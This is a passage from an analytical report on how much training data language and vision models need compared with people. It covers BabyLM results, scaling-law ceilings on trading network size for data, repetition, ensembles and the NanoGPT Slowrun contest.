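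The organisers therefore limited repetition in 2025. Models could read at most 1 billion words in total in the Strict track and 100 million in Strict-Small, or about ten passes through the data in each. Entrants could still use more computation by training larger networks, as *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) points out. In *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) retrained GPT-BERT under the new limit as a baseline, and no Strict entry beat it. Its best version averaged 63.0 on the language tests. The winning entry, which used a training method borrowed from image-generating diffusion systems, averaged 58.4. In Strict-Small, a model whose training concentrated on the words it predicted least accurately scored 58.3, one point above the best baseline.

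Some of the 2025 models matched a 70-billion-parameter Llama on BLiMP, but they did worse than both Llama and people on understanding. In one outstanding paper from the workshop, models trained on 100 million words were much worse than children at recognising when a speaker breaks an ordinary rule of conversation, such as staying relevant.

Charpentier and colleagues also gave the models tasks through a prompt, without further training, and concluded that learning from a prompt does not reliably emerge at this scale. They cite earlier work in which the internal mechanisms for it appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. That is about 19 to 38 times the 133 million tokens that a thirteen-year-old has heard (own arithmetic), and children can follow a new instruction long before thirteen.

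Pictures and feedback have not yet helped models, though they should if children learn efficiently because they can see and converse. In the 2025 interaction track, the winning model wrote story endings, which a larger model scored for coherence, readability and creativity. It averaged 54.4 on the language tests, well below the Strict baseline trained on text alone. In *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026), the organisers announced that they were merging the image and interaction tracks into the text tracks. No interaction entry had outperformed the Strict models, and no entry trained on images had beaten the baselines. Few teams tried either approach, so these results are stronger evidence against current methods than against the idea that pictures and feedback can help.

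### Recognising objects

Two projections of how much data vision needs, by the same researcher, differ by a factor of more than 400,000. In *How much "human-like" visual experience do current self-supervised learning algorithms need to achieve human-level object recognition?*, Orhan (2021) studied networks that learn from ordinary video without labels. He extended their learning curve and estimated that they would need about a million years of visual experience to match human accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of sorting photographs into a thousand categories. He warned that the estimate was very sensitive to his assumptions.

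Two years later, his *Scaling may be all you need for achieving human-level object recognition capacity with human-like visual experience* estimated the requirement at about 20,000 hours of video, or 2.3 years of continuous footage. A child who is awake sixteen hours a day would take about 3.4 years to see that much (own arithmetic).

The first projection increased only the amount of video. For the second, Orhan also increased the size of the network and the sharpness of the images, using up to 633 million parameters, 5,000 hours of video and images 476 pixels square. The scaling law for text shows why this could change the answer so much. In that law, part of the error depends on the size of the network, and more data does not reduce it. If the error that remains is close to the human error rate, the curve flattens just before the target, and a small misjudgement of its slope adds millions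 of hours to the projection. Enlarging the network lowers the level at which the curve flattens.

The later estimate is still a projection, because Orhan did not train the network it describes. That network would have 2.5 billion parameters and use input images 952 pixels square. The estimate also covers only naming objects in photographs, and a child of three or four has learned much else from the same years of seeing.

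### Remembering facts

For factual knowledge, the relevant quantity is how often a fact appears in the training text. In *From Data to Knowledge*, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) trained a smaller and a larger version of each of four network designs on about 5 billion tokens of Wikipedia. The eight models ranged from 172 million to 432 million parameters. They then asked the models multiple-choice questions about facts such as the capital of Uganda, and counted how many sentences in the training text mentioned both halves of each fact (here, Uganda and Kampala).

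The models knew common facts and missed most others. On facts that appeared at least 1,024 times, they chose the right answer between 79% and 89% of the time, and the larger models had no consistent advantage. On rarer facts accuracy was only 26% to 33%, and the larger version of each design did better. The researchers summarised the results with a formula for the probability of a correct answer after x appearances:

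$$F(x) = 1 - \frac{0.88}{(1+x)^{\alpha}}$$

A model that has never met a fact gets it right 12% of the time, partly by guessing. The exponent α measures how fast the model learns, and ranges from 0.084 to 0.120. Setting F(x) to one half gives the number of appearances that each model needs for an even chance of a right answer (own arithmetic from the fitted values):

| Design | Smaller version (172 to 247 million parameters) | Larger version (355 to 432 million) |
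|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 840 | 320 |
| xLSTM | 710 | 280 |
| Mamba-2 | 660 | 210 |
| Llama | 240 | 110 |

The larger version of each design needed about a third to a half as many appearances as the smaller one. Design mattered just as much, since the smaller Llama needed fewer appearances than the larger GPT-2.

These requirements help explain why knowledge takes billions of words while grammar takes millions. Almost every sentence contains an example of agreement, but a given fact may appear very rarely. Suppose, for illustration, that a fact appears once in every 100 million tokens. The larger Llama would need to train on 11 billion tokens for the fact to appear 110 times. A well-read twenty-year-old would have come across it about five times. After five appearances, the model would have a 29% chance of answering correctly, according to the formula. Christoph and colleagues did not test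 people on the same questions, so their study does not measure the gap between models and people on facts.

The formula also fits common facts badly. For the larger Llama, it predicts 62% accuracy at 1,024 appearances and 85% only at about 2.5 million (own arithmetic). In the experiment, that model averaged 85% on facts that appeared at least 1,024 times. Extending the formula to near-perfect recall would therefore overestimate the number of appearances needed, perhaps enormously. The counts are also rough, because two names can appear in a sentence that doesn't describe how they are related. The researchers leave open whether the advantage of larger models continues beyond a billion parameters.

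### How far the projections reach beyond their data

The next table compares the largest amount of data used in each experiment with the amount the researchers projected. The last column is this report's own calculation.

| Ability | Most data used | Projected need | Reach beyond the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, LSTMs | 80 million words | 10^10 to 9 × 10^31 tokens for human level | About 125 to 10^24 times |
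| Understanding, RoBERTa | About 30 billion words | 10 to 100 times more text for continued gains | 10 to 100 times |
| Object recognition, Orhan's later study | 5,000 hours of video | 20,000 hours for human level | 4 times, with about 4 times the parameters and 4 times the pixels |

Orhan's earlier figure of a million years is almost two million times the amount of video in his later study. His later projection deserves the most trust of the three because it extrapolates the least far beyond its data, although it extrapolates three quantities at once. The projections for agreement deserve very little trust, since even the most favourable extrapolates seven doublings beyond a series in which only some doublings improved accuracy.

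Later results also suggest that the grammar projection is not a limit on machines in general. BabyLM models came close to human scores on BLiMP with 100 million words, about a hundredth of the smallest amount projected for the LSTMs. This does not refute the projection for LSTMs, because the two tests contain different sentences and the winning models could use the words on both sides of a gap. It does show that a curve for one training method can be a poor guide to how much data other methods need. The billion-word threshold for preferring grammatical rules also fell when entrants changed the network and the training but kept the amount of text small.

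On BLiMP, the gap with a thirteen-year-old is close to one if only distinct text counts, but more than 450 for ELC-BERT if every pass over the text counts. For understanding, RoBERTa was still improving at 30 billion words, which is 300 times what the thirteen-year-old has heard and 75 times the total for the most literate twenty-year-olds. If Orhan's later estimate is right, object recognition needs less video than a person sees by the age of four. The starting values of 1,000 to one million are therefore far too high for basic grammar and for naming objects, and a projection that uses them is really about understanding and knowledge of the world. The learning curves for those abilities had not levelled off when the experiments stopped, so the experiments give only a minimum for the gap.

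## Would a large enough network need only a human amount of data?

One possible explanation for the gap, which Patel describes but rejects in his essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, is that today's networks are too small. Larger networks learn more from each example, and the brain is larger than any of them. Patel puts the brain at about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and frontier models at roughly 5 trillion parameters. If one synapse is equivalent to one parameter, the brain is twenty times larger. Developers might then reach human data efficiency by making networks ten or a hundred times bigger, without a new training method.

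This difference between brains and language models has a plausible explanation. Text has been plentiful and cheap for developers, while computation has been expensive, so they have trained fairly small networks on enormous amounts of text. A brain gets only one lifetime of experience. By Patel's figures, it has about 500,000 synapses for every token of language a person encounters, while a compute-optimal language model has one parameter for every 20 tokens (own arithmetic).

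### From the first scaling laws to the debate over GPT-3

The evidence that larger networks need less data goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020). They trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. The larger networks reached any given loss in fewer training steps and with fewer tokens. By their formula, a network 2.2 times the most compute-efficient size needs 45% fewer steps but 20% more computation. They suggested that big models might matter more than big data, and advised developers to use most of any extra computation to make networks larger. With ten times the computation, they recommended a network 5.5 times larger, trained on 1.8 times as much text.

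Hoffmann and colleagues later found that this advice came partly from a flaw in the experiments. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters, and developers usually lower it over a run so that the last steps make fine adjustments. Kaplan's team used a schedule designed for 130 billion tokens in every run, and took the results for smaller amounts of text from partway through. The learning rate was still high at that point, so losses were higher than a schedule of the right length would have given, and training on less text looked less effective than it was. When Hoffmann and colleagues matched the schedule to the length of each run, they found that network size and data should grow in equal proportion. Under their law, a larger network still needs less text to reach a given loss.

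When GPT-3 appeared in 2020, with 175 billion parameters, people on AI forums argued over whether it was already about as data-efficient as a person. It was trained on roughly a thousand times as much text as anyone reads in a lifetime. Its defenders replied that a person also learns from twenty years of sight and sound, and has a brain hundreds of times larger than GPT-3, so any remaining human advantage might come from size alone. Critics answered that a comparison that counts everything a person has seen should also count everything a person can do, including walking and handling objects. No experiment could settle the argument, because nobody had trained a brain-sized network on a human lifetime of experience.

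The scaling law available at the time did give a rough answer, though. Kaplan and colleagues had fitted this formula for the loss:

$$L = \left[\left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.74} + \frac{D_c}{D}\right]^{0.103}$$

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, as before. The fitted constants are N_c = 6.4 × 10^13 and D_c = 1.8 × 10^13. As N goes to infinity, the first term goes to zero and the loss depends only on D, so there is a limit to how far size can substitute for data.

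Hoffmann and colleagues list GPT-3's training text as 300 billion tokens, somewhat below Frank's figure of half a trillion. With that much text, the first term in the brackets is about 78 and the second is 60. The first term vanishes for a network of unlimited size, so the second could grow from 60 to 138 before the loss became worse than GPT-3's. Such a network would therefore match GPT-3 with 2.3 times less text (own arithmetic). GPT-3 was a poor example for the size argument because it was already very large for its training set, with fewer than two tokens per parameter, so making it larger would have saved little data.

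### How much data could unlimited size save?

Patel makes the same kind of calculation for a compute-optimal model, using the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues. He concludes, without showing the steps, that even infinitely many parameters would reduce the data needed by only a "factor of ~10".

With a fixed amount of computation, a developer who makes the network 1% larger has to use about 1% less text. The larger network lowers the size term, A/N^a, by a per cent of its value, and the smaller training set raises the data term, B/D^b, by b per cent of its value. At the compute-optimal point, the two changes cancel out:

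$$a\,\frac{A}{N^{a}} = b\,\frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

The size term is therefore b/a times the data term. If the network now grows without limit, the size term falls to zero and the loss drops. To bring the loss back to where it was, the developer can cut the text from D to some smaller amount D′, until the data term alone is as large as both terms were before:

$$\frac{B}{D'^{\,b}} = \left(1 + \frac{b}{a}\right)\frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

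Solving for the ratio of the two amounts of text gives the ceiling on the data multiplier:

$$\frac{D}{D'} = \left(1 + \frac{b}{a}\right)^{1/b}$$

The ceiling doesn't depend on A, B, E or the size of the original model. It is 8.5 with the exponents published by Hoffmann and colleagues, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. It is 7.1 with the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues, and changing either refitted exponent by its standard error of 0.02 keeps it between 6.6 and 7.8. These ceilings are this report's own calculations, and they suggest that Patel's factor of ten is slightly too high.

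A finite network can get most of this saving. According to the refit, making a compute-optimal network 20 times larger (Patel's ratio of synapses to parameters) cuts the data needed by a factor of 4.1. Making it 100 times larger cuts the data by a factor of 5.3 (own arithmetic). The maximum saving, a factor of seven or eight, equals about three doublings of data efficiency, and closing a gap of between a thousandfold and a millionfold takes ten to twenty.

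The older law is more favourable to size, but it still doesn't support the argument. Kaplan and colleagues fitted another formula for the loss during training, with exponents of about 0.076 for size and 0.76 for the number of steps. The same algebra gives a ceiling of about 23 (own arithmetic). They warned against applying this formula to very large models, and the fixed learning-rate schedule also affects it.

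### Why the ceiling depends on the starting model

The figure of seven or eight applies only to compute-optimal models. An overtrained model has a large size term and a small data term, so removing the size term saves far more data. The next table applies both sets of constants to models on either side of the compute-optimal point. Its last two columns use the refit, and the person is the well-read twenty-year-old with 533 million tokens. All the ceilings are this report's own calculations.

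| Starting model | Ceiling, Hoffmann's constants | Ceiling, refit | Tokens an unlimited network would need | Multiple of the person's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3: 175 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens | 2.2 | 2.8 | 109 billion | 200 |
| Chinchilla: 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 4.4 | 7.4 | 190 billion | 350 |
| EXAONE 4.0: 32 billion parameters, 14 trillion tokens | 19 | 54 | 260 billion | 490 |
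| Overtrained example: 8 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 55 | 166 | 90 billion | 170 |
| Patel's frontier model, upper figure: 5 trillion parameters, 200 trillion tokens | 4.1 | 12 | 16 trillion | 30,000 |

For the overtrained example, Hoffmann's constants give a size term of 0.175 and a data term of 0.084. An infinitely large network would have no size term, so its data term could grow to 0.259, about 3.1 times as large, without raising the loss. Since the data term shrinks with the 0.28 power of the amount of data, that network would need roughly 55 times less data (3.1 to the power 1/0.28).

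The refit gives 166 for the same model. Rounding the constants also changes the result. Besiroglu and colleagues found more precise constants for the original fit in comments in the paper's source files, including b = 0.2849 instead of 0.28, and these give 78. They also noticed that under the original constants the best ratio is about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla on 20. By that formula, Chinchilla was too large for the amount of text it was trained on, which is why its ceiling under the original constants is only 4.4.

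Most of the ceiling of 166 comes from reversing the overtraining. According to the refit, a compute-optimal model of 34 billion parameters would reach the same loss as the 8-billion-parameter model on about 645 billion tokens, 23 times less text. Letting that model grow without limit would then reduce the text needed by the usual factor of 7.1. The low estimate of the gap, 1,000, already excludes EXAONE's overtraining, so only the ceiling of seven applies to it, and unlimited size would reduce it to about 140.

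The amount of text an unlimited network needs depends only on the target loss. A starting model that wastes data has a higher ceiling, but this doesn't lower the requirement. In the table, the 8-billion-parameter model has the smallest requirement because its loss is the highest, and Patel's frontier model has the largest because its loss is the lowest. Even the smallest requirement is 170 times the amount of text a well-read twenty-year-old has encountered.

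The same law also predicts the loss of a brain-sized network trained on a human amount of text. With 100 trillion parameters and 200 million tokens, the size term is only 0.007, while the data term is 1.92. The network's loss would match that of a compute-optimal model with about 54 million parameters and 1.4 billion tokens (own arithmetic from the refit). That model would be smaller than any that Hoffmann and colleagues trained. The exact figures are unreliable because the calculation extends the formula far beyond the data it was fitted to, but by this law nearly all of the network's error would come from having too little text.

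Loss is an imperfect measure of understanding, since people predict the next token badly but still understand what they read. A huge network could conceivably understand more than a small one with the same loss. Kaplan and colleagues tested a narrower version of this idea by measuring models' losses on books, Wikipedia and other kinds of text they had not trained on. These losses depended almost entirely on a model's loss on the kind of text it had trained on, and hardly at all on how long it had trained. This evidence against a hidden benefit of size is only mild, because the networks had at most 1.5 billion parameters and the tests measured only prediction.

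### Does size help more in games?

Reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by acting and receiving rewards, allows a more direct comparison with people because both can play the same game. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) measured how the amount of experience a network needs depends on its size. The experiments used three simple video games from the Procgen collection, a one-on-one version of the strategy game Dota 2, and a toy task in which the network earns a reward for identifying a handwritten digit.

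Scores in games don't improve smoothly as the loss does. In StarPilot, a side-scrolling shooter, a player needs some skill at aiming and dodging to average 5 or 10 points, but not much more to average 15 or 20. Hilton and colleagues therefore replaced the score with what they call intrinsic performance, the least computation that would train a network of any size in the same family to that score. They found that it follows a law much like the one for text:

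$$I^{-\beta} = \left(\frac{N_0}{N}\right)^{c} + \left(\frac{M_0}{M}\right)^{d}$$

Here I is intrinsic performance and M is the number of interactions with the game. The letters differ from the paper's to avoid a clash with the law for text. N_0, M_0, c and d are fitted constants, and c and d determine β. The law fitted well in every environment once the researchers excluded the start of training. For the Procgen games, they trained each network for 200 million interactions and varied the number of parameters about 500-fold. For Dota 2, the runs lasted 13.6 billion to 82.6 billion interactions.

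On the hard version of StarPilot, they extrapolated the law to a network of unlimited width, which would reach the final score of their largest real network in about half the interactions. That network was already bigger than the compute-efficient size, so it had already achieved some of the possible reduction. Widening a compute-efficient network could reduce the interactions needed by a factor of at most about 4.3. Across the six combinations of Procgen game and difficulty, this ceiling ranges from 2.7 to 5.8 (own arithmetic from the fitted exponents). These ceilings are close to the one for text, even though the networks, tasks and training method all differ.

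Comparing people with a network of unlimited size shows how much of the gap in data efficiency would remain however large the network. A person playing StarPilot at three frames a second averages about 20 points after a few rounds. The unlimited network would need 18 million interactions to match that, about 10,000 times as many as the person. For Dota 2, Hilton and colleagues estimated that a person would need 50 to 500 hours to play as well as an unlimited network does after 5 billion interactions, which would make people 100 to 1,000 times more data-efficient.

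Hilton and colleagues don't consider the StarPilot comparison fair, because much of the difficulty in Procgen is learning to recognise basic visual features, which people can already do. They think Dota 2 may be a better test because the game is harder and the network receives structured information instead of raw pictures, although human players still bring useful intuitions. All the networks started untrained, and the researchers expect suitable pretraining to shrink the human advantage. The Dota 2 figure is also a crude estimate of human playing time, and the network results behind it come from a single run at each size.

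The fits have technical weaknesses too. The researchers took results for different amounts of training from snapshots of a single run, the same flaw as in Kaplan's experiments. Some of the larger networks had not trained for long enough, and results in reinforcement learning vary a lot between runs. Hilton and colleagues therefore advise against conclusions that depend on exact constants. They also can't extrapolate to scores higher than any of their networks reached, so the law can't be used to predict whether an unlimited network would eventually play better than those networks. The broad finding still holds, because even if the ceiling of four is off by a factor of two or three, most of the gap would remain.

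The task can change the data requirement far more than network size does. A compute-efficient network needed about 2,000 times as much training on Dota 2 as a network of the same size needed on the digit task. One likely reason is the delay between an action and its reward. In the digit task, the researchers made the training method credit each reward to increasingly long series of past actions, up to 256. The number of interactions needed to reach 99% accuracy rose roughly linearly with the length of the series. Longer delays add noise to the learning signal, so the network needs more experience to average it out.

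### Could the ceiling be wrong?

The scaling law is least reliable for networks with very few tokens per parameter, which is the case the size argument depends on. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the law mostly to networks with many tokens per parameter. A brain-sized network trained on Patel's 200 million tokens would have two tokens for every million parameters. The closest runs in the reconstructed data are five with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and Besiroglu and colleagues dropped them from their main fit because the formula could not describe them. Some of the five had losses up to 70% higher than other models with similar computation, and nobody has explained why. Including them lowers the ceiling to 6.4 (own arithmetic).

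Similarly, Kaplan and colleagues' formula fitted well except on their smallest training sets, of about 20 million tokens. They suggested that learning from so little text might follow different rules, and called the effect of data on very large networks "mysterious". Both failures make the ceiling uncertain, but neither is a reason to think it is higher. In the closest thing to a direct test, on 200 million tokens, Kim and colleagues estimated a ceiling of only 2.29 for a single network.

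The additive formula also assumes that a larger network learns no more from each extra token than a smaller one. The coupled law in *Skaling* drops this assumption and usually predicted losses better, so the true ceiling may differ from the one derived here. In the fact-learning experiments by Christoph and colleagues, larger networks did learn more from each example, but all of them had under half a billion parameters.

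Nobody knows how many parameters a synapse is worth, and a nerve cell may do more computing than a unit in an artificial network. But no conversion rate would cut the data needed by a factor of thousands, because the ceiling on the saving already allows for an infinite number of parameters. If a synapse were worth a tenth of a parameter, a brain-sized network would be twice the size of Patel's frontier model and would need 1.7 times less data, assuming a compute-optimal start. At a thousand parameters per synapse, it would need 6.8 times less (own arithmetic from the refit).

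The exponents matter much more. Patel writes that the result would be similar with other constants, which is true of the published fits but not of every possible one. If a and b are equal, the ceiling is 2^(1/b), so b = 0.1 gives about 1,000 and b = 0.05 gives about a million. In such a network, size could replace a lot of data only because each extra token would help so little, not because the network learned efficiently. With b = 0.1, halving the data term takes about 1,000 times as much text, compared with 6.6 times under the refit.

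A better training method would help by shrinking the data term. For an unlimited network to match Chinchilla's loss using the 533 million tokens of a well-read twenty-year-old, B would have to fall to between a ninth and an eighth of its present value, or the exponent b would have to rise from 0.366 to about 0.47 with B unchanged (own arithmetic from the refit). But the two constants tend to move together, so a higher b does not necessarily mean a smaller data term. Including the five excluded runs in the fit raises b to 0.452 but also raises B sixfold, which makes the predicted data term at 533 million tokens slightly larger.

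The constants can change with the text as well as the method. Besiroglu and colleagues cite DeepSeek's finding that higher-quality text shifts the best ratio towards fewer tokens per parameter. Patel concludes that people must be on a different scaling curve from current models, and the evidence supports him as far as size is concerned. Developers can't reach that curve just by enlarging the same network, but the scaling laws don't limit what a different way of learning could achieve.

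## How much data can extra computation replace?

Developers can use extra computation on a limited amount of text by training a larger network, going through the text many times, training several networks and averaging their predictions, or using one network's predictions to help train the next. To measure how much these methods help, researchers fix the text collection, set no limit on computation and look for the lowest loss on new text.

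### Going through the same text again

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, for up to 1,500 epochs. In one comparison, they trained two 8.7-billion-parameter networks, one with a single pass over 178 billion tokens and the other with four passes over 44 billion. The second network had a quarter of the text, but its final loss was only 0.5% higher.

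Each training step changes a network's parameters only slightly, so a single pass over a passage leaves much of it unlearned, and a second pass teaches the network nearly as much as a new passage would. After many passes, the network already predicts the passage well, and most of what it can still learn is wording peculiar to that passage, which doesn't help with other text.

Muennighoff and colleagues expressed this decline as a formula for D′, the amount of fresh text that would be worth as much as the repeated text:

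$$D' = U + U R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right)$$

U is the number of different tokens in the collection, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a constant estimated at about 15. By this formula, each pass is worth about 6% less than the one before. Four passes are worth as much as one pass over 3.7 times as much fresh text, sixteen are worth 10.5 times as much, and no number of passes is worth more than 16 times as much (own arithmetic). Four passes give nearly the same loss as four times as much fresh text partly because the loss depends only weakly on the amount of data. Having 7% less text raises the data term of the refitted scaling law by less than 3%.

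Under the formula, repetition can make a dataset worth at most 16 times what it is worth in a single pass. The practical limit is lower, because the formula doesn't account for harm from extra passes. Some networks trained for 44 passes got worse partway through training, and the formula greatly underestimated their final loss. Muennighoff and colleagues expected that better regularisation, which restrains a network from fitting accidental details of its training text, could prevent this.

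They also found that when text is scarce, networks should be much larger than compute-optimal. For 100 million tokens, the compute-optimal network for one pass has only about 7 million parameters. The lowest loss came from networks with 20 to 60 times as many parameters, trained for roughly 20 to 60 passes, which took around 7,000 times as much computation. Extra parameters lost their value faster than extra passes, so they advise spending more of any additional computation on passes than on parameters. They tested this advice on 25 billion tokens, where a network with 27% fewer parameters than the usual rule gives reached a lower loss for the same computation.

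### Regularisation and ensembles

Kim and colleagues found that with 200 million tokens, making more passes over the data or adding parameters soon stopped lowering the loss. Even with the number of passes tuned for each network size, a tenfold increase in parameters lowered the loss by less than 0.1, and a 1.4-billion-parameter network did worse than one with 600 million. The usual weight decay of 0.1 is too weak to stop a network that large from overfitting. The best weight decay was 0.8 for a network with 150 million parameters and 3.2 for the two largest networks.

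With these settings, a larger network always did better, and its loss followed a power law:

$$L = 3.43 + \frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}}$$

Here N is in billions of parameters. Because the exponent is close to one, doubling the network removes about half of the loss above 3.43. In the law by Hoffmann and colleagues, doubling a network removes only about a fifth of the size term. Stronger regularisation therefore makes size far more useful, but the benefit runs out sooner. The floor of 3.43 is an estimate of the best loss that a single network of any size could reach on this text. Repeating the experiment with three random seeds changed such estimates by at most 0.02.

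An ensemble can go below that floor. Kim and colleagues trained several networks separately on the same 200 million tokens, each with different random starting parameters and a different order of text, and averaged their predictions. Three networks of 300 million parameters each did better than the estimated floor for a single network. The team cites a theory that text often contains several clues to the same answer, any of which is usually enough. On this theory, a single network tends to learn one clue and neglect the others, while separately trained networks learn different ones.

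The training settings that work best for a single network differ from those that work best for members of an ensemble. Giving each member more passes over the data and less weight decay made it overfit more, but lowered the estimated loss limit for an ensemble of 300-million-parameter networks from 3.34 to 3.27. The next table converts the losses into data multipliers. Those marked with an asterisk are this report's own calculations, using an exponent of 0.23 and a floor of 1.9 for the standard recipe. These values closely reproduce the two published multipliers.

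| Method, on 200 million tokens | Loss | Data multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe, best size and number of passes | 3.75 | 1 |
| One network of 300 million parameters, strong weight decay | 3.57 | 1.6* |
| One network of unlimited size (estimate) | 3.43 | 2.29 |
| New 300-million-parameter network distilled from eight | 3.36 | 2.8* |
| Eight networks of 300 million parameters | 3.32 | 3.2* |
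| Unlimited number of 300-million-parameter networks (estimate) | 3.27 | 3.7* |
| Unlimited number of networks of unlimited size (estimate) | 3.17 | 5.17 |

The 5.17-fold multiplier comes from two extrapolations, first to an unlimited number of networks and then to networks of unlimited size. The best ensemble the team actually built had five 1.4-billion-parameter networks, each of which made about twice as many passes over the data as the best single network of that size. Raising the multiplier from 2.09 to 3.75 therefore took about ten times the computation (own arithmetic).

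An ensemble of eight also takes eight times as much computation to run as one of its members. To avoid this, Kim and colleagues used distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. They generated text from the ensemble, mixed it with the original 200 million tokens and trained a new 300-million-parameter network on the mixture. This network kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement over the best single network of the same size. Distilling a single 300-million-parameter network into a new one of the same size also lowered the loss, to about 3.43. Both gains came without any new human text.

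### What did the Slowrun achieve?

Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) is an open contest for this kind of research. Entrants get 100 million tokens of web text, or about 75 million words. A child would hear that many words by about age six at Frank's soft upper bound. The entry with the lowest loss on a separate sample wins, and the main track has almost no limit on computation. Q Labs, the group behind *q0*, based its first entry on the findings of Kim and colleagues, using very strong weight decay and a 2.7-billion-parameter network.

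The organisers reported a data multiplier of 2.4 at the launch in February 2026, then 5.5, and then 10 in March. They also said 100 might be feasible by the end of the year. On 19 March, Q Labs announced that an ensemble of networks with 1.8 billion parameters each, 18 billion in total, had matched a standard model trained on a billion tokens.

The figures of 2.4 and 10 have different baselines. At launch, the organisers compared their entry with modded-nanogpt, a training recipe that its developers had optimised for speed. A commenter in the Hacker News thread *NanoGPT Slowrun* questioned this choice, and someone replied that modded-nanogpt also needs much less data than the original NanoGPT. The later figure of 10 is consistent with the reference series in *q0*, which comes from nanochat, a simpler recipe that makes a single pass through the text. The next table compares the main records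 with that series. The multipliers before June and the processor-hours are this report's own calculations, which assume that all the losses come from the same test sample.

| Date (2026) | Main change | Processor-hours | Loss | Multiplier against nanochat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 February | One network with strong regularisation | 6 | 3.402 | 3.9 |
| 27 February | Average of eight such networks | 54 | 3.264 | 5.2 |
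| 7 March | Each network also learns from the previous one's predictions | 130 | 3.126 | 8.0 |
| 19 March | More repeated layers, larger networks | 700 | 3.045 | 10.1 |
| 23 April | More networks and several design changes | 2,200 | 3.001 | 12.1 |
| June | Hundreds of saved copies from five training runs (*q0*) | – | 2.987 | 12.9 |

Measured against a single baseline, the multiplier rose 2.6-fold between the launch and 19 March, rather than the roughly fourfold implied by the reported figures. Ensembles accounted for much of the early progress. Repeating layers was another way to use more computation without more text. Each network in the March ensemble ran its text through layers 15 to 24 five times in a row before finishing, which made the network deeper without adding parameters.

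Training each network on its predecessor's predictions also helped, although both had learned from the same text. The text shows only one option for each next word, but a trained network assigns a probability to every word, so its predictions also indicate which other words would have been plausible. In the June entry, leaving out this step would have lowered the multiplier at 256 passes from 12.0 to about 10.8 (own arithmetic).

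*q0* also reduced the computation needed to build ensembles. Q Labs raised and lowered the learning rate in cycles of two passes and saved a copy of the network at the end of each cycle, so one training run produced dozens of different networks. The team then used a small sample of unseen text to weight each copy's predictions. The best combinations included copies that did poorly alone but avoided errors that the others made.

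The contest's time-limited tracks, which each use one machine with eight processors, show how much computation it takes to replace data. By late April or early May, the best entries had multipliers of 4.4 with fifteen minutes of training, 6.1 with an hour and 7.5 with two hours. The April record in the unlimited track used about 1,100 times as much processor time as the fifteen-minute entry and had a multiplier 2.7 times as high (own arithmetic from the records). But some of the progress needed hardly any extra computation. In the one-hour track, nineteen successive improvements, such as reshuffling documents and averaging parameters from different points in training, raised the multiplier from 3.9 to 6.1 in two months.

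These results make a multiplier of 100 by the end of 2026 look very unlikely. The multiplier rose from 3.9 to 10 in three weeks but had reached only 12.9 by June, and getting to 100 would take almost three more doublings. *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026), a paper from August, still calls the Q Labs method the contest's official solution. The paper describes the ensemble as distilled into a single model, but Q Labs left that step for later, so its record still requires running many networks for every prediction.

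More of the same computation would not raise the multiplier to 100. When *q0* went from 256 passes to 960, its multiplier rose only from 12.0 to 12.9. At that rate, reaching 100 would take about 10^16 times as many passes again (own arithmetic). The nanochat series stops at 2 billion tokens, so it cannot measure a multiplier above 20. Extending it to 10 billion tokens suggests that an entry would need a loss of about 2.5 to 2.6 to reach 100. The record loss would have to fall by roughly as much again as it did between February and June, and each further reduction has become much harder. The organisers' forecast therefore depends on someone inventing a substantially different method.

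### Do diffusion models make better use of repeated text?

Diffusion language models may be one way to gain more from repeated passes over the same text. An ordinary model learns to predict the next word, so it gets the same problems on every pass. A typical diffusion model learns to restore words hidden at random. Different words are hidden on each pass, so the model keeps getting new problems from the same text and should take longer to memorise the answers. ELC-BERT, which learned in a similar way, won BabyLM's smallest track after more than 2,000 passes over its text.

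*Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) proposes a scaling law that relates a diffusion model's loss to its number of parameters, the amount of unique text and the number of passes over that text. The researchers want to use the law to predict how many passes a model can make before it gets worse. They argue that text will be the lasting constraint, especially in mathematics, medicine and languages other than English.

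In the 2025 BabyLM challenge, the winning diffusion model scored below the GPT-BERT baseline, which is evidence against a large advantage for diffusion models. But both models were limited to about ten passes over the training data, and a diffusion model may need many more before any advantage appears.

The comparison also has to include a well-regularised ordinary model. Any model that tolerates repetition will look good against the standard recipe that Kim and colleagues started from, because that recipe overfits. Slowrun entrants delay overfitting in ordinary models with weight decay and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. A diffusion model would have to beat their models on the same text to show that filling in hidden words makes better use of data.

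### Why the multipliers can't be multiplied together

The ceiling for repetition is 16, the estimated ceiling for ensembles is 5.17, and the Slowrun's multiplier is 12.9. Multiplying these figures together would be meaningless, because it would count the same savings several times. The Slowrun entries already use repetition, strong regularisation and ensembles, and the standard recipe behind the 5.17 already includes as much repetition as helps it. Without this overlap, the product of about 1,070 would be enough to close the low estimate of the gap between machines and people.

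Two multipliers can be chained only if the second method's baseline is the first method. Suppose the original recipe needs D₀ tokens to reach some loss, an improved recipe needs D₁, and a further improvement needs D₂. Then

$$\frac{D_0}{D_2} = \frac{D_0}{D_1} \times \frac{D_1}{D_2}$$

The middle term, D₁, cancels only if it is the same number in both fractions, so both comparisons must use the same intermediate recipe, loss and text. Two methods that each cut the data needed by a factor of three on the original recipe may cut it by much less than a factor of nine together. Repetition and ensembles, for example, both extract information that a single pass over the text misses, so their savings may overlap. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) describes heavy regularisation, ensembles and its own approach as "competing answers to one question", which is how to use computation when there is no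 more text to train on.

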